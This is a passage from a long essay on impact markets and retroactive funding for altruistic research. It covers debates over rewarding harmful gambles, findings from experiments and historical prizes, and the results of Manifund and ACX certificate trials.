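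Ofer made a similar point about publishing. An essay with a major insight into building more powerful AI may earn its author nothing today, but an impact market could pay for it. Ofer expected almost all alignment researchers to agree that if such an essay had a transformative effect, the effect would have more than a 10% chance of being extremely harmful. A commenter who had argued that impact markets created no new problem of this kind replied that Ofer's point had changed their mind.

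Ofer also claimed more broadly that most projects with a substantial chance of preventing an existential catastrophe have a substantial chance of causing one. Drescher found this unusual because it is hard to think of many ways a typical forum post could do harm. That seems right, since most such posts have little effect. But investors looking for large payments would favour the few projects that might change a great deal, and those projects carry the greatest risk of serious harm.

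### How grants and start-ups compare

The recipient of an ordinary grant doesn't pay for harm either. If the $30,000 gamble goes wrong under a grant, the researcher keeps her salary and the foundation doesn't have to pay for the $300,000 in harm. But the foundation decides whether to fund the project before it starts, and if it cares about the world, it weighs both outcomes and turns the project down. In an impact market, the investor makes that decision, and he can ignore the harm unless he also cares about the world. The foundation sees the project only afterwards, when a lucky result looks worth buying.

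Grants can go wrong when one optimistic funder pays for a project that all the others have rightly refused, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. That funder must at least believe the project is a good idea, whereas an impact market can fund a project even if nobody believes that.

One commenter under the post asked why charitable projects should face a stricter test than start-ups, whose investors also can't lose more than they put in. Another replied that limited liability, the legal rule that protects those investors, also encourages people to take risks at others' expense. Its supporters accept this, the commenter said, because too few people would otherwise back anything new. The reply was that a start-up usually grows if its product is good and closes if it is bad, and people it injures can sue. This is a good answer for projects that could do lasting damage all at once, such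 as releasing a pathogen or publishing a dangerous insight, but a much weaker one for projects such as a training course that funders can stop paying for.

Ofer also argued that an impact market would add projects that no altruistic grantmaker had chosen to fund, and that these would be more likely than average to be harmful. Contrarian research is in this group too, but its lack of funding is weak evidence of harm if the funder merely thought the idea wouldn't work, and no evidence if the funder never saw the proposal. Ofer accepted that an efficient market would find good projects that grantmakers missed, but objected that its prices wouldn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

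### Judging projects as they looked at the start

Drescher's team proposed that retroactive funders compare a project's expected value at the start with its actual value, and pay for whichever is lower. The $30,000 gamble had an expected value of −$100,000 at the start, so under this rule nobody would buy its certificate even if it went well.

Taken literally, though, this rule also makes harmless long shots unprofitable for investors. In the earlier example of a contrarian project, the funder saw a 5% chance of a success worth $2 million, so the project was worth $100,000 at the start. The investor could receive at most that amount, and only if the project succeeded. Even if he put its chance of success at 20%, he could expect only $20,000 back on his $100,000. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt noted that the full proposal was more complicated. Any workable version, however, has to use the starting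 value to decide whether a project deserves payment, but not to cap the price.

Alexander's pricing rule for ACX handles harmful gambles better, although he doesn't discuss how it would treat harm. The rule divides the grant a funder would have made by the probability of success, so a funder that would have granted nothing for a harmful gamble pays nothing even if it goes well. Now suppose a project has a 90% chance of doing good worth $100,000 and a 10% chance of doing harm worth $300,000. It is worth $60,000 on average, so the funder pays $60,000 divided by 0.9, or about $67,000, if it succeeds. Since it has a 90% chance of success, investors receive $60,000 on average, which is the project's value with the harm deducted.

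Hindsight reduces the payment for a harmless long shot, but it can also lead a funder to pay for a harmful gamble. The harmful gamble would have been worth taking if its chance of going well had been above 75%. A funder that would have estimated 50% beforehand might, after seeing the gamble go well, recall having thought 80%. It would then judge the project sound and, under a simple pass-or-fail test, pay the full $100,000.

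Ofer and Cotton-Barratt also expected many funders to prefer buying whatever impact they like over following such a rule, because that principle is easier to explain and spread. They also warned that someone could launch a safe project and add risky activities later. The builders replied that the certificate would then describe a different project from the one that took place. Ofer answered that this works only if the description is specific, and that a certificate in a new organisation might not have a specific one. Drescher agreed that organisations were a poor fit and preferred to limit the market to finished texts such as papers and books.

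### Keeping risky projects off the market

Organisers can also refuse to list dangerous projects. *Impact Markets* suggested this in 2022, though Alexander noted that the organisers would have to be smart enough to recognise the dangerous ones.

For the 2024 ACX round, Alexander announced that the organisers would screen projects before listing them and remove any that risked severe harm. They would also encourage retro funders not to pay for projects that, judged from when they began, could have caused harm. He wrote that his team had previously avoided AI safety and effective altruism community-building, which he understood to be especially dangerous fields for an impact market. The screen didn't exclude all AI safety work, since *Retro funder profile & Manifund team recs* (Munn, 2024) listed AI alignment among the areas open to investors.

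Screening projects one by one makes more sense than banning a field in which some work is plainly harmless. But almost any useful AI research "could have caused harm", so the instruction to funders needs a threshold for how likely and how serious the harm has to be, which the announcement doesn't give.

A project may also start to look dangerous only after the organisers have listed it. Drescher's team ran its market on its own server, so it could hide or delete any certificate or shut the whole market down. It also offered Ofer and Cotton-Barratt places on a committee to vet certificates. These controls help, but hiding a certificate doesn't undo the work, and shutting a market wipes out the holdings of people who invested in good faith. Organisers may hesitate to shut a market for that reason, and they may be unable to if it runs on a blockchain with nobody in charge.

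The builders of impact markets may also have a financial interest in continuing. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt pointed out that founding an impact market is itself a gamble of this kind, since its founders could sell certificates in their own work if the market did great good and would lose little if it did great harm. They wanted such work to be funded only by prospective grants. The builders promised not to enter their own certificates in contests they judged, and were willing to keep their work on impact markets out of other contests too, but they wanted to keep rewarding other people for making the markets safer.

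### Coordination and collateral

Retroactive funders could agree not to buy certain kinds of work, but an agreement among today's funders wouldn't bind a new funder who appears in five years. The people building impact markets replied that anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already reward dangerous work. They doubted that investors would put much money into projects that the major funders hadn't said they wanted, and noted that long-running prizes don't seem to routinely cause catastrophes.

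Ofer asked why other people's ability to cause harm should make launching a market a better idea. Drescher compared the market to a bazaar whose owner worries about thieves selling stolen goods there. If security is good enough, the thieves will keep selling elsewhere, and the new bazaar won't add to theft. Ofer thought the comparison failed because no large scheme of retroactive funding for catastrophic risks existed for people to keep using instead. Ofer's objection seems right for a large market, which would create incentives that don't exist now. The builders' point about cautious investors is more convincing for a small market with a few named buyers, like the 2024 ACX round.

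A commenter called Harsimony suggested making participants post collateral, which a retro funder could destroy if it judged the project harmful. This would work well for the $30,000 gamble. The investor expects a profit of $20,000 and has a 50% chance of losing his collateral, so any collateral above $40,000 would deter him, even though the possible harm is $300,000. Deterring a project with a small chance of disaster would take much more. If a project at the same cost had a 99% chance of doing good worth $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the collateral would have to exceed $6.9 million. Harsimony acknowledged that large amounts could discourage risky projects that were good on balance. Contrarian projects would suffer most, because judges who already disliked the idea would decide whether to destroy their backers' collateral.

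Other commenters preferred compulsory insurance, which would pay for whatever harm a trusted board later found. Insurers would have to estimate the risks in advance. But the researcher would have to buy the policy before starting, when she might not yet plan to sell certificates, and no insurer could cover a global catastrophe.

Letting sceptics bet against the certificate doesn't help. Ofer explained that if it has a 10% chance of being worth $1 million, its fair price is $100,000 however harmful the project is, and anyone who bets on a lower price will lose money on average.

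### How the funder's first opinion returns

Judging a project by how it looked at the start protects against rewarding lucky gambles, but it also makes payment depend on the early opinions that retroactive funding was supposed to bypass. The funder could compromise by keeping its original doubts about harm and dropping its doubts about success. It would then pay in full for a working test for withheld answers if it had thought the test harmless but impossible, and pay nothing if it had thought the test too dangerous to build. *Impact Markets* offers some support for this approach. Alexander conceded that judging harm weakens the case for certificates, but he expected it to be somewhat easier to recognise potential harm than to tell whether a plan will work.

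The compromise works when failure is harmless. A mathematician whose unusual approach leads nowhere has wasted some time and money. But when failure does damage, the expected harm per success depends on the chance of success. Suppose that the contrarian project, with its 5% chance of a $2 million success, does $100,000 of harm whenever it fails. The funder expects nineteen failures for every success, which would do $1.9 million of harm, so under Alexander's rule it would pay only $100,000 for a success. An investor who puts the chance at 20% expects four failures for every success and would consider $1.6 million fair. They agree about how much harm a failure does, but disagree about the chance of success. That disagreement didn't affect the price when failure was harmless, but now the funder's pessimism cuts the payment by 95%.

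In alignment, harm may more often come from research that succeeds, since a test that doesn't work can't improve anyone's AI. The funder can ignore its original estimate of success and look at how companies have used the finished test. That is fairer to the researcher than relying on fears about her proposal, but there may be little evidence to go on. Ofer argued that usually nobody can reliably tell whether work on existential risk has helped or hurt, and gave the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

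Some contrarians also disagree with their field about what is harmful. A researcher might believe that publishing a technique will make AI safer, while most funders consider it reckless. If she publishes and nothing bad happens before the payment date, she may have been right or merely lucky. A funder that pays her based on that result will also pay reckless people who were lucky, but a funder that sticks to its original judgment will refuse her even if she was right.

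## What experiments and historical studies of prizes show

Economists have studied several parts of retroactive funding separately. Some have paid people only for their later results. Others have compared scientists whose funders tolerate failure with scientists whose funders don't, or counted the inventions and papers that followed prizes.

### Paying only for later results

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested Manso's theory by asking people to run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round, players chose the location, the amounts of sugar and lemon, the colour and the price, from more than six million possible combinations. Every player began with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling sour, expensive green lemonade in the business district. The manager had never tried other locations and suggested that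 they might need a very different strategy.

The best strategy was to sell sweet, cheap pink lemonade near the school. But a player who moved there earned less than the manager had until they made large changes to at least two other choices. Searching for a better strategy therefore lowered profits at first, while adjusting the manager's recipe brought small, safe gains.

The study had 379 subjects, of whom 144 took part in the main comparison. The groups differed only in how they were paid. One group received a fixed wage, and another received half the profits from all 20 rounds. A third group received half the profits from only the last ten rounds, so bad results in the first ten did not reduce their pay. Ederer and Manso called this third scheme the exploration contract.

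Two more groups, with 149 players in total, had the exploration contract, but a player's game ended after ten rounds if their total profits were below 800 francs (the game's currency). Players could pass this test by following the manager's advice. In one of these groups, anyone whose game ended early received 250 francs ($2.50) as compensation.

| Pay | Choices outside the business district in rounds 1–10 | Players who ended at the school |
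|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half the profits from all rounds | 51% | 40% |
| Half the profits from rounds 11–20 | 82% | about 80% |
| Same, but a poor start ends the game | 47% | 45% |
| Same threat, with compensation | 59% | 65% |

Players with the exploration contract were twice as likely to end at the school as players who earned a share of every round's profit. They also made the highest average profit over the whole game, so their experiments paid for themselves. The fixed-wage players did fairly well, but they spent less time on each decision and kept poorer records of what they had tried.

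The threat of ending the game early removed most of the benefit. Compensation restored some of it, but this result is less certain because the last two figures in the right-hand column leave out players whose games ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone and looked at locations after ten rounds, the effect of compensation on finding the school was not statistically significant.

The contracts might have worked as hints, since someone who earns nothing for ten rounds might guess that the experimenters want her to explore. Ederer and Manso therefore showed both contracts to another 70 players and had each roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those who rolled the exploration contract, 69% ended at the school, compared with 39% of the others.

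Retroactive funding resembles the exploration contract in that only the eventual result earns money. An impact certificate resembles it more closely than a plain prize does, because a researcher with an investor, like the players, risks nothing of her own. But if the retro funder judges her before her experiments have had time to work, she is more like the players paid for every round, who did worst in the main comparison. If her investor pays in instalments and can stop after a disappointing first year, she faces the same threat as the players whose games could end early.

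### How unlikely a success can be

Ederer and Manso also ran a simpler game, in which 30 people prospected for gold over two rounds. One mountain yielded gold half the time. A second mountain either yielded gold every time or was empty. Players knew the chance that it had gold, but could find out whether it did only by trying it.

When that chance was 35%, 24 of the 30 tried the second mountain first under the exploration contract, which paid them a tenth of the second round's revenue. Only nine did so when they earned a tenth of the revenue from both rounds. Ordinary performance pay would have had to be 27% of the revenue to make exploring worthwhile for a player who cared only about average earnings.

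The exploration contract stopped working when the chance was 5%. Only two players tried the second mountain first, and 17 stayed at home because the contract paid them nothing for the first round. The employer's expected profit was about 59 units, compared with 76 under ordinary performance pay.

The players were right to avoid the second mountain, because it had only a one-in-twenty chance of being rich and, even then, yielded on average only twice as much as the familiar one. Contrarian projects often have similar odds, so they make sense only if a success is worth far more than an ordinary result. Paying after the results are in is therefore not enough to encourage them unless the payment also rises with the value of the success, as it does under the ACX rule.

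Both games also differ from research in that the software calculated each player's profit immediately and without error, so nobody had to persuade a judge that selling pink lemonade was a good idea. In terms of the investor's condition, the recognition probability was 100%. If customers near the school had needed 15 rounds to get used to the lemonade, the exploration contract would have rewarded the players who stayed in the business district. Nor did anyone tell the players that the school was a bad location, so exploring it didn't mean defying expert opinion.

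Huang and two co-authors (2025) registered a repeat of the lemonade experiment, titled *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"*. They planned to recruit at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States, and the trial was still listed as ongoing in March 2026. A successful replication would make the original result more trustworthy, but the replication uses the same task, so it can't test what happens when success takes years to recognize.

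### Scientists with room to fail

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, with three projects. The reviewers liked the two that built on his earlier work. They unanimously disliked the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought DNA added to a cell had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence. The NIH gave him the grant and advised him to drop the third project, but he put nearly all his effort into it.

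By 1984 Capecchi had strong evidence that the method worked, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for work that grew out of it. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) retells the story and adds Capecchi's comment that his funding would have ended abruptly if the evidence had arrived too late.

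Capecchi's contrarian project got done because he spent a prospective grant on something other than what its reviewers wanted. The reviewers doubted that his method would work, so showing that it did was enough to change their minds. But we can't infer from one famous success how many scientists took similar risks and failed, or how many followed their reviewers' advice.

Azoulay and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that funds biologists in the way Manso's theory recommends. It chooses people instead of projects, so a scientist can abandon a failing idea and start another. An appointment typically lasts five years, and the institute usually renews it at least once. Scientists who aren't renewed get two more years of funding while they wind down. The standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five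 years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

The institute's first review is lenient. About 15% of investigators lost their appointments at that point, compared with 28% of those who reached the second review. Better results raised a scientist's chance of renewal at the second review but made no clear difference at the first.

Comparisons are difficult because Howard Hughes picks scientists who are already outstanding. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, who still had to get most of their money elsewhere, chiefly from the NIH. They estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from characteristics such as career age, type of laboratory, earlier NIH funding and the number of highly cited papers from their own laboratory. After removing people with no good counterpart in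 the other group, they had 69 investigators and 348 award winners. They gave the most weight to award winners who resembled the investigators, then compared how each group's output changed.

Appointment was associated with a 39% increase in papers overall. The increase was 55% for papers among the most cited 5% of their year, and 97% for the top 1%. The investigators also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, relative to others of the same year, than anything they had published before their appointment. Their papers used newer keywords, overlapped about 10% less with their own earlier subjects and were cited in a wider range of journals.

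The rise in both hits and flops suggests that the investigators took bigger risks, because a funder that had only picked the best scientists would expect more hits and fewer flops. But Azoulay and colleagues couldn't rule out that the selection panel was good at spotting people who were about to try something new. The investigators also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers did.

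This is good evidence for tolerating failure but not for retroactive funding, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays in advance and doesn't buy results. An impact certificate would give a researcher similar security only if her investor promised years of support and let her change projects.

The timing of the results is also discouraging for an investor. The two groups published at about the same rate for three years after appointment, and the Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead only after four or five. A retro funder comparing the groups at three years would have had no reason to pay the Howard Hughes group more. In the earlier example of a contrarian project, an investor who waits five years instead of three needs a 41% chance of recognition instead of 34%.

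Azoulay and colleagues followed the scientists' work for longer, until 2006, more than a decade after appointment, so they could detect research that took five or even ten years to attract attention. But they measured success mainly by citations, which depend on what other scientists find useful. A correct paper that the field still ignored would have looked like a failure.

Azoulay and colleagues found one sign that reviewers remained sceptical of the investigators' ideas. When the investigators applied for NIH grants, review panels gave them worse scores than the comparison group, even though they were producing more of the most-cited papers. This result fits the common complaint that NIH panels dislike exploratory work. Azoulay and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation, that people with secure funding put less effort into their applications.

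### Prizes for problems the sponsor chose

The Royal Agricultural Society of England paid for results. Each year it announced which kinds of farm machinery it would reward at the next year's show, then tested the entries. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) matched records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 with British patents to see whether inventors became more active in the categories for which the Society offered prizes.

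They found that larger prizes and medals drew more entrants and that patenting also rose. These effects persisted from 1856 to 1872, when the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation: machines for tilling and draining land, then machines for growing and harvesting crops, then machines for preparing crops and animal feed. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence, so the results probably don't just reflect the Society offering prizes where inventors were already busy. The effects of cash prizes and gold medals were even larger in those years.

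Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency for inventors to switch from one kind of machine to another when the Society announced a prize. If inventors had switched, the prizes might not have increased invention overall. Patenting also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the announcements which problems were important.

So a prize can draw people to a subject that isn't already fashionable. But the sponsor has to name the subject, and the Society named problems it considered important. Six of the 16 gold medals it offered were for harvesting machinery, in which British farming lagged well behind American. Someone with a good answer to a question the Society didn't care about gained nothing from the rotation.

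The judges could also reward inventions that nobody had asked for. The Society announced 205 silver medals but awarded 498, giving the extra ones to entries that impressed the judges on the day. These extra medals were closer to open-ended retroactive funding than the announced prizes. But Brunt and colleagues measured how inventors responded to announced prizes, so their results don't show whether anyone tried something unusual in the hope of winning an unannounced medal.

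The Society was better at rewarding unexpected solutions to familiar problems. Its engineers measured how much force it took to pull a plough and tested reaping machines on a working farm, so a newcomer whose machine worked didn't need the approval of anyone in the trade. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick. Established manufacturers complained that the system encouraged too much competition, and one objected that somebody would always be trying to find an improvement.

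These tests cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, which was a major reason the Society later held fewer competitions. Many questions in alignment research have no comparable practical test for an answer, at any price.

The cash awards averaged only about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and manufacturers said even the winners didn't recover their costs. Medals had a larger effect than money, probably because the Society's approval helped sell machines. A researcher whose results nobody can sell would get less from a medal, though it might improve her reputation enough to win the next grant.

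The Royal Society of Arts also awarded prizes for inventions but had more trouble attracting valuable inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its prizes between 1750 and 1850, found that people whose inventions had commercial value usually took out patents and bypassed the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, whereas the agricultural society let inventors have both a patent and a prize.

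If people with a better way to earn money ignore prizes, a large share of entrants will have no alternative. In research, these entrants would include contrarians whom every grantmaker had misjudged, but also many people whom grantmakers had rejected for good reasons. The judges would have to be able to tell the two groups apart.

The agricultural evidence can't show whether prizes encourage slow research. Entrants who patented their inventions most often applied for the patent in the year of the show, about a year after the Society announced the prize. Brunt and colleagues used this quick response to identify the effect of the prizes. If a prize had started someone on a ten-year project, the resulting patent would have appeared long after the year in which the researchers looked for an effect.

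In 1714 the British government offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of experiments, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed even partial payment until 1773. This happened even though everyone agreed that the problem was important and the government had promised the money by law. For an investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere, a 15-year delay would have removed more than three quarters of the payment's value.

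### Where scientists go after a prize

A prize for finished work can also influence people who had no part in that work. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined 405 scientific prizes and 11,539 topics on which their winners had each published at least ten papers. It compared each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years, as measured by papers, citations, and the number and standing of the scientists involved.

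The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the comparison topics in the year after the award. Ten years later they were producing 40% more papers and receiving 33% more citations. They were also attracting 37% more new scientists, about half of whom were at the start of their careers, and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists.

Jin and colleagues describe the link between prizes and topic growth as non-causal. A prize committee may know that a topic is about to grow before its publication figures show it, in which case the topic would have grown anyway. Extra money doesn't seem to explain the growth, at least among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, where the number of grants stayed level after the prize.

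Even if prizes do cause the growth, they cause it in topics that have already won recognition. Before the award, the winning topic was no more neglected than the five similar topics, and one of its researchers had impressed a committee. The prize may have rewarded contrarian research from 20 years earlier, but young scientists who join the topic after the award aren't being contrarian by following a success. They may also have left, or never entered, a topic that no committee had noticed.

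Earlier studies that Jin and colleagues cite found that scientists tend to move to new topics after winning a prize. A retroactive payment might therefore encourage exploration by giving security to researchers who have already convinced their field once.

Prize money was only weakly related to a topic's later growth. Topics grew much more when the winner had started working on them recently. This might mean that a prize has less influence when recognition comes late, but the measure doesn't distinguish a scientist who made a discovery 30 years ago and waited for colleagues to accept it from one who worked on the topic for 30 years and made the discovery last year.

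The study also leaves out successes that no committee recognized. The International Congress of Mathematicians, which awards the Fields Medal, has acknowledged that its medallists were only a selection from a much larger group whose impact was at least as great. Jin and colleagues also cite evidence that, although the number of prizes has grown, they have become more concentrated in a small network of elite scientists and their former students. Excellent work in mathematics often goes without a prize even though mathematicians can check one another's proofs. An investor backing someone outside the main networks, in a field with no proofs to check, should probably assume an even lower chance of recognition.

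## Trials of impact certificates, from the 2015 Impact Purchase to Manifund

In the 2015 Impact Purchase, Christiano and Grace bought certificates from people who had already finished altruistic projects, so each seller had found some other way to pay for the work. There were no investors, and nobody had to risk money before the results were in. A trial like this can show that people will sell certificates and that a buyer can price them, but it can't show whether an investor would back a project that grantmakers doubted.

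In its review of 2023, Manifund mentions a few small experiments with retroactive funding before its own, but no notable impact market. Manifund began as an offshoot of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Austin Chen, who co-founded both, and Rachel Weinberg built the first version of Manifund's market in less than two weeks.

### The forecasting round of 2023

Alexander wanted to run a whole round of ACX Grants on certificates but tried something smaller first. He and Chen chose projects related to forecasting, which Alexander felt qualified to judge, and promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful ones. Only accredited investors, who under American law must be wealthy or have a high income, could buy certificates. These investors funded 18 projects in March 2023, according to Astral Codex Ten, though Manifund's review gives the number as 20.

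About six months later, five judges, including Alexander and Chen, put a dollar value on each project. Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. At those prices, 17 of the 18 projects would have lost their investors money. Alexander and Chen then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the number of profitable projects to three.

Investors had spent $33,220. The judges valued the projects at $21,125 in total, and the two higher offers raised this to $31,125. Founders who had kept shares in their own projects were due part of that, including $4,324 for the two projects with raised offers. Investors therefore received at most about $26,800, or 81 cents per dollar invested. One investor turned $300 into $7,500, so the others together got back at most 59 cents on the dollar.

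The table lists four of the five projects the judges rated highest. Each project's total value is calculated from the shares people held and the amounts they paid or received.

| Project | Value at the investors' price | Final offer for the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| Course on rationality at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a forecasting tournament for students | about $5,000 | $9,200 |
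| Manifolio, a tool that tells Manifold users how much to bet | about $5,300 | $9,200 |
| Study of forecasts about the long-run effects of policies | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The last of these is the closest to ordinary research. David Rhys-Bernard analysed 25,000 forecasts about the results of seven randomized experiments, and the resulting paper became part of his doctoral thesis. He did what he set out to do and Alexander thought the work valuable, but his investors lost a third of their money.

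Some of the losses were predictable. Alexander had said beforehand that he would spend between $20,000 and $40,000, while the prices investors paid implied that all the projects together were worth $45,000. Chen offered another explanation in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. The best-funded project had raised $8,000, of which 93% came from a member of the founder's family. Without that money, investors had spent about $26,000, which he thought was reasonable compared with the judged value of $21,000 to $31,000. He was right that a relative's investment is little evidence of what outsiders thought of the project. But his comparison excluded the relative's money from the costs while still counting the project's judged value in the benefits.

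Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10, and Chen gave it 6. They agreed that the mechanism worked, since projects got funding and nobody found a way to cheat. Alexander's main complaint was that he and Chen disagreed with many of the investors' choices, a serious failing in a market meant to fund what the retro funders will want.

### A success that nobody else bid for

Max Morawski, who taught at the University of Maryland, proposed workshops on rationality and effective altruism. He expected about ten students and got 60, many of whom wanted an advanced class. Benjamin Cosman had bought the whole project for $300 and made 25 times his money.

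The course was a successful bet against the prevailing opinion in one respect. Alexander had doubted that it would work because he expected a few people to come once and then drift away, and a full classroom changed his mind. But everyone on the panel already agreed that such a course would be a good thing. One commenter said that it was close to parody for a panel of rationalists to find that talking to people about rationalism had a huge impact, before anyone knew what the students would go on to do. Alexander arrived at a value of $100,000 by estimating how many students might later give to charity or take up useful careers. He distrusted the figure because the same reasoning would make recruitment look better than every other kind of project.

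Morawski didn't gain much from the market, either. He had set his price so low and sold so much that the entire $7,500 went to Cosman, and Alexander had to invite Morawski to ask for a separate payment towards his expenses. Apparently no other investor saw how promising the course was. If others had, their bids would have raised the price and given Morawski more to spend. One perceptive investor is enough to get a neglected project funded, but it takes at least two for competition to raise the price the researcher gets.

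### A price that nobody would pay

The Base Rate Times presents forecasts from prediction markets in the style of a newspaper. Its founder, Marcel, offered certificates at a minimum valuation of $20,000 and found no buyers. He built the site anyway with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000. That would have made it the second most valuable project in the round, based on the offers before two of them were raised.

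Investors were right to pass on this project, because the price was too high and they would have lost 70% of their money. Alexander pointed out that in an ordinary grants round, Marcel could have asked for his costs, up to $6,000, and everyone would have been content. Under a certificate system, he also had to guess what judges would pay half a year later, and guessing too high left him with nothing.

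Commenters suggested fixing the share that founders sell at 75% and using the auction to set the price, which the founder could accept or reject. One of the organisers replied that the auction had already worked much like this, except that founders chose their lowest acceptable price in advance. The organiser liked the idea of a standard share, though. It would have helped Morawski, who would have kept a quarter of his $7,500. It would have helped Marcel only if he had been willing to accept a much lower valuation after seeing the bids.

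### What a median does to a lone enthusiast

Devansh Mehta's project was the closest in the round to a contrarian bet. He was building an impact market for investigative journalism in India, using hypercerts to record ownership. He had a fellowship from the Ethereum Foundation and grants from two other organisations. Alexander found the plan confusing, because he had struggled to start a tiny impact market among rich people who love strange institutions, and Mehta was attempting a much more ambitious one among people who had never heard of the idea.

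Four of the five judges recommended fairly small payments for Mehta's project, and the median of all five recommendations was $1,000. The fifth judge, Marcus Abramovitch, who was on the panel because he was Manifold's top-ranked forecaster, recommended $50,000. That was more than twice the combined value of all 18 projects at the median prices.

With five judges, the median is the third-highest figure, so Mehta's investors would have been offered $1,000 whether Abramovitch had written $1,500 or $5 million. If Alexander had used the average instead, Abramovitch's actual figure alone would have brought the offer to at least $10,000.

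If each of five judges independently has a 20% chance of recognizing the value of an unpopular success, there is a 67% chance that at least one will recognize it, but only a 6% chance that at least three will. A panel that pays the median is therefore far less likely to recognize such work than five funders who can each buy certificates separately. If the judges talk to one another and share a background, the chance that at least one recognizes it would probably be lower than 67%, because they would tend to miss the same things.

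There are still good reasons to use a median. Under an average, a judge spending someone else's money can direct most of the budget to a favourite by naming an enormous sum. Chen thought $50,000 was absurd for some design mock-ups and a bit of code that nobody was using yet. He may well have been right, in which case the median worked as intended. But it would have produced the same payment if Abramovitch had been the only judge to understand what Mehta had achieved.

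Alexander and Chen raised their offers for OPTIC and Manifolio above the median because they liked those projects more than the panel did and had the money to pay more. Alexander also invited anyone who valued a certificate more highly to outbid him. Christiano's original scheme would fund an unpopular project in this way, but it needs a dissenter with their own money to spend, and Abramovitch had only given a score.

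### Why the judges had to predict after all

Mehta's project wasn't finished after six months. Judges were instructed to value unfinished work by its current state and what that suggested about its future, so a project 95% complete should score slightly below a finished one. Abramovitch wrote in the comments that he saw a 5% to 10% chance of the project being worth more than $1 million. Chen replied that this sounded much more reasonable than valuing it at $50,000 with certainty, but that nearly all of the value still lay in the future.

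The two men were making the kind of prediction that retroactive funding is supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander admitted this, and felt that the round had let down both Mehta and the concept. The judges had assessed a bizarre and very ambitious plan before it had results, and had doubted it as grantmakers usually do.

Alexander therefore let Mehta and his main investor, Carl Saldanha, choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting for the project's final outcome, when he would pay nothing if it had failed and up to $10,000 if it had succeeded. The offer was meant generously, but the cap removed most of its value. Even at the 5% to 10% odds given by Abramovitch, the project's greatest admirer, the later payment was worth at most $500 to $1,000 before any allowance for the wait, so taking the cash was at least as good.

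One commenter on the results warned more broadly that paying for unfinished work could lead investors to predict judges' predictions and end up rewarding hype. Another argued that early payment dates favour quick results, which might matter little for work on an urgent problem such as Covid but could be very damaging for research on long-term risks. Alexander answered that he had kept the trial short to learn from it quickly. He compared his role to buying out a start-up's first backers partway through its growth, long before anyone knows how the company will turn out.

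### Guessing what the judges want

The project that had raised $8,000 used it to subsidize prediction markets on Polymarket, where people bet real money, and everything went as planned. But the judges couldn't see why these markets were better than the many others on the site, and thought they already knew enough about how real-money markets compare with play-money ones. The founder's backers had correctly predicted that he would succeed, but the judges didn't value the result as the backers had expected. Carrying out a project successfully doesn't settle a disagreement about whether it was worth doing.

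One reader thought the funders could easily avoid this waste by writing a short first impression of every proposal. Investors would then know which projects the judges considered pointless and could concentrate on predicting which would work. Alexander objected that his previous grants programme had attracted about 500 applications, and that commenting on all of them would take longer than choosing the winners himself. He also hoped that a mature market would have dozens of potential buyers with different tastes. Another reader suggested charging for the impressions, so that the funder would write them only when an investor valued the information.

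Published impressions would reduce the number of projects that nobody wants, but they would also discourage investors from backing any project whose importance the funder doubts, including those where a finished result might have changed its mind. An investor could ignore them, but he would be betting against the only buyer he knows about. Having more independent buyers would help more. A commenter compared this to diversification in finance, because with enough buyers, each one's quirks matter less and investors no longer need extra profit to compensate for the risk of misreading a single buyer.

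### Smaller rounds and essay contests

Manifund tried certificates in AI research almost immediately. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety, was offering $225,000 in prizes for essays on the risks and timing of advanced AI. Manifund thought entrants might want to sell part of their possible winnings in advance. Only five essays had certificates, and none of them won. Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. It had contacted entrants without being an official partner in the contest, which probably made it harder to succeed. The certificates also had little to offer, since investors were paying for essays that entrants had already written.

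A contest with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, removed the first of these obstacles. ChinaTalk was a full partner and offered $6,000 for essays making bold predictions about China's future. Manifund had expected between 50 and 100 entries, but its page for the contest lists nine projects. Competitors found the certificates confusing, and no investor showed interest in speculating on essays.

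The Manifold Community Fund, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024, was a better test of the mechanism. Manifold was the retro funder and paid $16,000 for 12 projects that helped its users. The fund judged projects every month for three months and offered to buy certificates each time, because slow feedback had been a problem in the earlier forecasting round. One participant in that round, who had received $540, admitted that he had finished none of the code, data or paper he had promised, and partly blamed the lack of regular deadlines.

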